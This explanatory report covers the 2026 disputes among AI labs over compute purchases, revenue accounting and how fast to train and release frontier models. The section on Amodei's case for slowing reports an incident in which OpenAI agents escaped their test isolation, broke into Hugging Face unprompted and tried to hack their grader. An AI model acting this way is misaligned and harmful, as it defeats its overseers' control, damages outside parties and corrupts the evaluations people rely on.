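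Warren calculated that OpenAI could fall up to $300 billion short of its commitments. She started with the company's projections of $100 billion in revenue in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, then generously assumed that revenue would reach $200 billion in 2029 and stay at that level through 2033. Revenue from 2028 through 2033 would then total $1.1 trillion, against commitments of $1.4 trillion.

The calculation is rough. It overstates the gap by assuming no growth after 2029 and by leaving out revenue before 2028. The same letter cites projections of $30 billion for 2026 and $60 billion for 2027, and including them would cut the gap to $210 billion. But the calculation also understates the gap, because it treats all revenue as available for infrastructure when OpenAI must also pay its staff and other bills. On these figures, OpenAI would need either much more revenue than it was projecting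 or a great deal of outside money, and Altman had already said it might raise more money.

Warren asked him to answer by 13 February. She wanted to know what OpenAI owed in the next twelve months, what it would do if its models stopped improving, and whether it had discussed federal guarantees for data centres with the government.

### The counter-accusation of April 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic was struggling to keep its services running, and OpenAI turned Amodei's accusation back on him. On 8 April, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", arguing that his caution now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive" (Ghaffary, *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*).

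The memo compared the two companies' capacity, and taekim gives the most detailed account of its figures in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

| | OpenAI, by its own account | Anthropic, as OpenAI estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | Not given |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | Not given |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| End of 2026 | Not given | 3–4 GW |
| 2027 | "Low-double-digit" GW | 7–8 GW |
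| 2030 | About 30 GW | Not given |

OpenAI's lead in 2025 was half a gigawatt, or about 36 percent. The much larger lead promised in the memo depended on capacity that OpenAI did not yet have. OpenAI told investors it had identified more than 8 GW, and a source told taekim that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from. That left about 8 GW of the 30 GW goal unaccounted for. New deals could also change the estimate for Anthropic, and outside forecasters later expected the company to end 2026 with 5 to 6 GW.

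The memo's economic argument is that compute generates the revenue to buy more compute. Quartz summarises it as a cycle in which more infrastructure allows OpenAI to train better models, and better models and newer chips lower the cost of each answer. The savings pay for better products, which bring in customers and revenue for the next round of infrastructure. Plentiful capacity also lets OpenAI serve hundreds of millions of people, many of whom pay nothing, while a lab short of chips has to ration them or charge more.

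If the cycle works, a shortage does lasting damage. A lab that misses one round has less money and weaker models for the next, much as the lab in the newsvendor example lost future business with each customer it turned away. Extra capacity gives a lab a commercial advantage, as a person who worked on OpenAI's infrastructure told the Financial Times: "even if our model is less good, we can just serve it" (published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*). But if the extra capacity does not bring in enough revenue from customers, a lab that borrowed for it starts the next round with more debt instead of more money.

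Four days after the investor memo, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not buying enough compute. She also accused Anthropic of making its "revenue look bigger than it is" and put the overstatement at roughly $8 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026).

The second accusation is about accounting. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $20. A company that reports gross revenue counts $100 and treats Amazon's share as a cost, while one that reports net revenue counts $80. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company reports gross revenue because it is the actual seller and Amazon only distributes the product. Both companies say they follow standard accounting practice.

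The difference could change which company looked larger. Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion at the end of March, and OpenAI's had been $25 billion in February. Subtracting Dresser's $8 billion would leave Anthropic with $22 billion. That is still more than twice the $9 billion Anthropic had reported for the end of 2025, so there would still be the surge in demand on which OpenAI's other accusation depends.

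Anthropic responded to OpenAI's investor memo by pointing to an earlier statement from Rao, its finance chief, about a deal with Google and Broadcom for roughly 3.5 GW from 2027. Rao called the deal Anthropic's largest compute commitment yet and part of a "disciplined approach". OpenAI also sent its memo to investors whose money it needed, while both companies were preparing to go public.

A shortage alone does not prove that Anthropic planned badly. In the newsvendor example, a lab that sensibly orders for the middle of the range will run short half the time. To show a mistake, OpenAI would need evidence that Anthropic should have expected more demand, or that it gave too little weight to the customers it would lose. The memo's argument relied on hindsight, as its own wording makes clear.

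### Companies that can afford to be wrong

Google and Meta had reached the same conclusion as OpenAI, though they faced much less danger. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that investing too little was a dramatically greater risk for the company than investing too much. He said Google could use surplus infrastructure in its other businesses. He was more cautious in a November 2025 BBC interview, saying that no company, including Google, would be immune if an AI bubble burst.

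Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the podcast Access in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible in three years and Meta had built for it to arrive in five, he said, the company would be badly placed for what he considered the most important new technology. The next month he told investors that Meta could use spare compute in its advertising business and, at worst, slow construction until it needed the capacity it had already built.

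Nadella was more cautious, telling Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had not wanted Microsoft to buy too much of a single generation of chips and then carry the depreciation for four or five years. Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis thought Nadella had turned cautious too early, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Even a very profitable company can worry about buying at the wrong time, though Nadella was concerned about wasting money rather than about bankruptcy, as Amodei was.

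All three companies have raised their capital spending forecasts since the start of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) tracks these forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX*. They cover buildings and equipment of every kind, though AI accounts for most of the recent growth.

| | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
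| Microsoft | More than $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |

Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion lower than its July forecast, but the company attributed the cut to late deliveries from outside suppliers of capacity. Together with Amazon, the three companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

The newsvendor example shows why a rich company can reasonably order more than a start-up with the same forecast. The lab that ordered $50 billion of serving capacity and sold only $20 billion of services lost $5 billion a year. That is about a fortieth of Google's planned capital spending for 2026, and Google could cover the loss from advertising revenue and order less the next year. A start-up would have to persuade investors to cover it after missing its forecast by more than half, and if it had signed a take-or-pay contract, it would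 have to keep paying for capacity it wasn't using.

The best order is larger for a company that has other uses for idle chips. In the version of the example where turned-away customers also take their future business elsewhere, the best order was $40 billion. Suppose a company like Meta can recover 30 of the 50 cents it paid for each idle unit by using the chips to choose advertisements. Each excess unit then costs it only 20 cents, F(K) rises from two thirds to five sixths, and the best order rises to $45 billion. The possibility of bankruptcy lowers a start-up's best order.

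Zuckerberg's reasoning therefore gives OpenAI little support. He could accept a loss of $200 billion because Meta would survive it, but $200 billion was about ten times OpenAI's annualised revenue when Altman wrote his post. OpenAI needs another argument, such as the compute cycle in its memo, to show that the same gamble makes sense for a company without a large profitable business behind it.

The rich companies' protection is also shrinking. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five biggest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations bring in. They increasingly borrow and issue shares to cover the difference, while growth is slowing in some of the older businesses that help pay for AI. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's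 parent company, lost almost $500 billion of market value after its October results showed advertising revenue growing at its slowest rate in five quarters. A fall in the share price makes issuing shares a more expensive way to raise money and puts managers under pressure to spend less, though it does not bankrupt a company.

### The reported disagreement inside OpenAI

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, may have had doubts about the pace of spending. In early April 2026, The Information reported that Altman had left her out of important financial meetings. Nusca (2026) noted in *Things are getting weird on OpenAI’s leadership team* that since August 2025 she had reported to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, an unusual arrangement for a chief financial officer. Friar had also reportedly been sceptical of plans to list the company's shares in late 2026.

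Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed targets for revenue and new users. Friar, who could see OpenAI's accounts, had reportedly made an argument close to Amodei's, warning colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

*OpenAI Has Missed Key Growth Targets* quotes a joint statement to CNBC in which Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous". They said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can".

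Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, took the denial as confirmation. Rolfes (2026) argued in *OpenAI* that healthy companies don't need to announce that their leaders agree, and that when executives call such a report ridiculous, it is usually close to accurate. This is weak evidence, because people would probably have read silence as confirmation too. The statement's wording is more useful, because two executives can agree to buy as much compute as they can and still disagree about how much they can afford.

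Rolfes's argument from the contracts was stronger. He counted more than $1.15 trillion of obligations to seven suppliers and calculated that Oracle's contract alone would require OpenAI to pay $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue he expected it to have that year. But some of the commitments that he wrote "do not flex downward" had already shrunk. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had dropped plans for a data centre in Britain and an extension to its site in Abilene, Texas, and that its $100 billion deal with Nvidia had become substantially smaller.

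Friar's reported caution about the stock market listing fits what she told staff in August, which was that OpenAI would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). There is little sign that caution prevailed on compute. OpenAI had told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion by 2030, and ThePrint's *OpenAI has just the right person to curb its wild spending* (2026) described this as a retreat from $1.4 trillion. But the two plans cover different periods. The earlier plan averaged $175 billion a year over eight years, and the later one about $120 billion a year over five.

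By July, a private presentation put OpenAI's spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, or $171 billion a year, almost back to the original rate. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautioned that part of the increase may come from a broader definition. Over the same five years, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. According to Stan, the projected shortfall shrank even as planned spending rose because OpenAI's partners were financing much of the construction.

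## The dispute over how fast to release models

More compute lets a lab train and release models sooner, so the executives who argue over how much of it to buy also argue over the pace of releases. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Their agreement didn't settle who should set the pace, or whether a company that wants everyone to slow down should keep racing until others do.

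By the end of 2026, much of the dispute was about training and internal use rather than release. A lab's staff get new models first, so the lab can hold back a release and still use the model to build a stronger one.

### Why labs might move faster than they want to

A lab that takes another two months to test a model risks losing customers and staff to a competitor that releases first. The competitor faces the same risk, so both hurry, even if both would prefer to move more slowly. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so a lab that counts only its own losses will test too little. If this argument is right, a lab can take the extra two months without risking its customers and staff only when a rule makes its rivals take them too.

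The labs accept most of this reasoning. Amodei has written that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued on 30 November that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Their critics disagree with them, and with each other, mostly about the remedy.

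Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, wants regulators with the power to punish. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) called the current race for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and argued that the industry can't be trusted to police itself. He said the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

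The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Liability is little help against the danger he has in mind, because courts can act only after the harm occurs.

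Others object to letting companies arrange a slowdown themselves. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and the labs have sought an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The political theorist Hélène Landemore would let a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments decide the pace (Landemore, 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*).

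### Amodei's case for slowing now

Amodei's position changed quickly during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine each powerful model, and the government could block its release. He thought that stricter measures might become necessary but that it was too early to design them. Quartz (2026) reported that two of his colleagues called the same month for a way for labs and governments to slow or pause development together.

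By September, Amodei wanted to slow the growth of the models' abilities as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

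Amodei's other reason was an accident at OpenAI. During an internal security test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei noted that other labs, including Anthropic, had seen milder versions of this. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is his own judgement, and the accident is better evidence than the forecast.

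Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause when others called for one in 2023, because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment (whether an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

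His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

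### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that rivalry can also raise standards, because a leading company can start a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safer practices to avoid losing something they want.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the person to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

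Some practices have spread. Several companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve that have done so. However, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, so pressure from governments may explain much of the spread.

Embedded evaluators are better evidence for Amodei's theory. Within hours of his September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Two months later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an OpenAI pilot with METR and three other groups. OpenAI had its own reason to act after the Hugging Face incident, but its promise came very soon after Anthropic's. Copying also goes the other way. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that OpenAI published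 measurements of its training progress in November even though they would help competitors, and quotes a former OpenAI researcher saying that this was more than Anthropic had shared. None of these practices requires a lab to delay a model, which is a greater sacrifice and the one Amodei now wants his rivals to make.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In a footnote, he adds that a company can still raise standards without leading, though less powerfully. His case for staying in front therefore holds only if the extra influence that comes from leading reduces risk by more than the extra speed increases it. Amodei says Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but his stories about job candidates show only that influence exists, not how large it is.

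### Five principles for legislation

The November essay proposes a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. The June plan would have stopped dangerous models from reaching the public, whereas the proposed law would also restrict what labs do before release. Lifland answered the essay point by point the next day.

| Principle | What the law would require | Lifland's response |
|---|---|---|
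| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Supports it |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outside testers, with government power to block release, training or internal use | Supports it, but expects disputed judgements |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access | Supports it |
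| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a much stronger model to improve later ones | Promising, but too short |
| Pacing the frontier | A block on training or deploying models above set levels of ability unless safety and security have kept up | Would rather cap the compute that labs use for AI research |

Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), complying with the law would not protect a company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness.

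The speed limit, the most unusual proposal, would set a waiting period so that people have time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Labs have used AI for years to write routine code and filter data, so a ban on all self-improvement would forbid ordinary work. At the other extreme, Amodei thinks a model could soon be able to build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and that no company should let this happen.

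Anthropic also took several steps on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, joining dozens who had already moved. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse.

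Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay happens once, and Anthropic's researchers keep working during it.

A waiting period applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The second estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, so they are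 more useful for ranking the measures than for predicting dates. They suggest that the wait matters more than the more widely publicised training delay.

### The objection that Anthropic is still racing

Critics had been making this objection well before the November essay. In September, Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine, but wrote that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, some of whom accused it of bringing the whole industry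 closer to self-improvement.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, applies the objection to the race to the top itself. He argues that if Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety, it encourages competitors to race on both. He considers this a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, as he believes they are. He also cites Amodei's admission that a company can raise standards from second place.

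Amodei replies that Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly for six years and has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so large. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build powerful AI safely.

This answers the people who want Anthropic to stop, but not Mowshowitz's argument, which a company could satisfy by staying behind the frontier. The new measures are a partial answer. Moving senior staff away from building models is a real sacrifice, although investors seem not to have minded, since the shares rose about 7 percent at the market open after the announcement. But Anthropic calls the measures experiments, and it had already dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

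Karpf distrusts the evaluators for a similar reason. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy penalties. An evaluator who works alongside much better-paid Anthropic staff may apply for a job there. OpenAI's pilot tries to limit this problem with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But a company that can withdraw access at will still has power over its evaluators. Amodei's November proposal would change that by legally requiring companies to grant access.

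### Gradual release as a safety method

OpenAI has traditionally argued that releasing models helps make them safe, because millions of users will find dangers that a lab's staff didn't think to test for. On this view, a lab should release a model to a limited group, watch how people use and misuse it, fix what goes wrong and then widen access. Frequent small improvements also give employers, schools and legislators time to adapt, while a lab that works in secret for years could surprise them with a much more powerful system. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, and Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* of June 2023 includes a section on "Deployment Safety and Learning".

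OpenAI's recent policy papers apply similar reasoning to government. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges lawmakers to agree on basic safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve. OpenAI also argues that people who defend computer networks have a temporary advantage over attackers and need advanced AI while that advantage lasts. This is a good argument against holding back every powerful model, because doing so would prevent defenders from using those models to fix flaws.

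The method works best when mistakes are small and there is time to learn from them. Neither condition is certain to hold for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A phased release began two days later, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

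OpenAI soon released more models. Its *Research* page lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October. A legislature can hardly react in five weeks, though OpenAI can learn something about misuse in that time. No regulator set the timetable. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the US government's pre-release review is voluntary and that Europe has none.

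A careful release also can't prevent harm that a model does before release, as in the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal test. OpenAI now plans for this, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

Labs can both slow down and release models gradually if they slow development and keep the improvement between releases small. The two goals conflict when a lab delays releases but continues training at full speed, because the next public model will then be a bigger jump from the last.

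### The case against slowing

According to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal as a gift to China and, two days after the essay appeared, called its premise a "sick conspiracy". The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) mocked Amodei and told him to "shut up and dribble". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already opposed slowing down. Nvidia might sell fewer chips to a slower industry, and Anthropic might benefit from rules that suit its existing practices.

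The argument against slowing down is that if American labs do so and Chinese labs don't, the world gets equally powerful AI from a different country, and the safety work done in the meantime may not affect the models that matter. Slowing down also delays medical and economic benefits. A slowdown may fail anyway, because companies can't agree on what to limit or check that everyone complies.

Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh, yet he hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. A slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too. He proposes tighter controls on chip exports to hold China back, along with cooperation on safety, and argues that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland, by contrast, concludes from the same short lead that the United States needs an international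 agreement. Neither objection applies strongly to Anthropic's training delay. If it postpones new capabilities by only a few days, it has very little effect on either the lead or safety.

Amodei also takes the harm from delay seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But his argument to Dwarkesh Patel about slow drug approval implies that where trials or factories are the bottleneck, delaying models by a few months would probably delay cures by less.

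Agreeing on a limit is difficult. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on log-perplexity, which measures a model's average error in predicting each token (a word or piece of a word). Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

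Suppose two labs' models make the same total prediction error, 126 units, on the same passage. One model divides the passage into 180 tokens and scores 126 / 180 = 0.70 per token. The other uses 210 tokens and scores 126 / 210 = 0.60. If labs agreed not to go below 0.68, only the second model would have crossed the limit, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring the error per character would fix this problem, and Pachocki wanted to use other measurements too. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet specify the first limit or the evidence that would let a lab go past it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting every leading developer to agree would be harder still.

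### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for earlier cures. Others depend on facts. The case for binding rules assumes that labs test models less, or less carefully, when a competitor is close behind. Release records could show whether testing periods shrink at those times, although faster tools might also shorten them.

Amodei's strategy depends on competitors copying restraint even when it hurts them. If they use the delay to get ahead, a safety-minded leader loses influence and the industry doesn't slow down.

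Nobody has established how much of the industry's speed comes from competition. Amodei attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's growing role in research, and a lab with no rivals could use AI in the same way, though it might wait longer between models or spend less on compute. If competition accounts for little of the speed, development would slow only slightly even if all the labs agreed to stop competing and kept to the agreement, and governments would have to limit the research itself to slow it further.

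## Did demand arrive for the capacity that was bought?

The argument over spending is easier to test than the argument over pace, because both companies' revenue for most of 2026 has come out. Demand arrived, but it was most surprising at Anthropic, which had ordered less capacity. OpenAI grew quickly for part of the year and then stalled.

Anthropic reported its revenue in its share prospectus, and Rijo gives the quarterly figures from it. OpenAI's figures have leaked. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's figures for the first half of the year. The third-quarter figure comes from *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

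| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $5.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $6.7bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | About $10bn |

The comparison overstates Anthropic's relative position because Anthropic reports gross revenue. In April, OpenAI estimated the overstatement at about 27 percent. If the same share applied later in the year, Anthropic's revenue would have been about $8.5 billion in the second quarter and $12.4 billion in the third. Anthropic would still have overtaken OpenAI in the spring.

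### How Anthropic ran short

In May 2026, Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had planned to grow about tenfold that year. Its actual pace could make it 80 times as big, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes. Amodei said he was hoping for "more normal numbers."

The table compares Anthropic's run rate with steady tenfold growth a year from $9 billion, which gives 9 × 10^(m/12) billion dollars after m months. The February figure comes from the newsletter Augment Pulse and the May figure from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

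| | Anthropic's run rate | Steady tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9bn | $9bn |
| February 2026 | $14bn | $12–13bn |
| End of March | $30bn | $16bn |
| Late May | More than $47bn | $23bn |
| End of July | $65bn | $34bn |

In February Anthropic was still close to its plan. By the end of March its run rate was almost double the plan, and it stayed at about double until July. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so compute ordered through its usual channels in February could not have arrived by April.

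Capacity may have been tighter than it appears from the table. Amodei told Patel in February that Anthropic had not bought enough for another year of tenfold growth, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for that much growth. But revenue is a poor guide to how many chips a lab needs. According to Kahn, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers rose only 135 percent.

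Monthly growth in the run rate slowed after March, from almost 50 percent to about 25 percent in April and May and 18 percent in June and July. In dollars, growth hardly changed, at $7 billion to $9 billion every month. A company would grow like this if its sales depended on steady deliveries of new capacity, but also if its customers were becoming less eager. The run rate alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

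### What happened to the customers

Anthropic rationed its capacity. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported that Anthropic metered usage more strictly from 8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays. A source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* that the company also scheduled training around the busiest hours. OpenAI responded to the peak-hour caps by saying it would double its own limits.

OpenAI was short of compute too, though the extra capacity from its larger orders probably made the shortage milder. It scrapped its video model Sora partly to free up chips, and set new daily limits for Plus subscribers. Google had limited free access to its Gemini 3 model after a surge in demand the previous November.

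Tech Brew wrote that frequent outages were pushing some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors, but didn't give the hours of downtime or the number of clients. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of the overall effect. Its revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter, just after the worst complaints, while OpenAI's rose by $1 billion. If many customers left Anthropic for OpenAI that spring, they spent little there, though some may have gone to Google instead.

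Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September. Companies usually calculate this by taking the customers they had a year earlier and dividing what those customers pay now by what they paid then. Customers who have left count as zero. If 100 customers each paid $1,000 a year ago, 20 have since left, and the remaining 80 now pay $11,250 each, retention is 900 percent. The figure therefore shows that existing customers as a group spent far more, but not how many of them left. It also leaves out people who tried Claude during an outage and never signed up.

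By the third quarter, a lack of capacity was probably no longer Anthropic's main limit. Revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, even though the company had just rented a lot more compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. A company that can't serve its existing customers would not normally cut prices, although new models that are cheaper to run may explain some of the cuts.

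Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown mostly on the models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

### Renting a rival's data centre

A competitor provided Anthropic's fastest relief from its shortage of computing capacity. By the end of 2025, xAI had equipped its Colossus 1 data centre with about 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026, and on 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take over all of the site's capacity.

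The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts within a month, while its 5 GW agreement with Google and Broadcom would not begin delivering until 2027. On the day of the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its paid Claude Code plans and ended the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers.

Musk wrote that he could lease out Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. He wanted more than a million chips running there by the end of 2026. SpaceX told its investors that the deal with Anthropic would let it earn money from unused capacity, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

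Parekh writes that Colossus 1 reportedly ran at 11 percent utilisation while xAI used it for training, compared with 40 percent or more at other labs. Utilisation here means the calculations a training run performs as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum. A low figure can result from idle chips or inefficient software, so it doesn't show how much of the site was spare.

xAI's problem was not a lack of chips. 董, in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，"算力租赁"ARR高达260亿美元*, describes the departure of key researchers and doubts about whether the lab could develop strong models itself. She also relays a report by The Information that xAI had spent months training its coding model on Claude's answers, and that some engineers continued after Anthropic cut off access. Building quickly had given xAI plenty of compute, but that didn't bring it the customers that OpenAI's compute cycle would predict.

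Colossus 1 did give SpaceX valuable capacity to rent out. The original price was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Parekh estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion or more, so Colossus 1's 300 megawatts would cost about $15 billion, and the rent would cover that in roughly a year. The true period is longer, because SpaceX has running costs and the agreement also covered some capacity at Colossus 2.

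Google became the second large buyer in June, when it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The deal covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips and supporting equipment, so Google pays roughly $8,400 per chip each month. Google was short enough of compute to rent from a rival even though it planned to spend nearly $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026.

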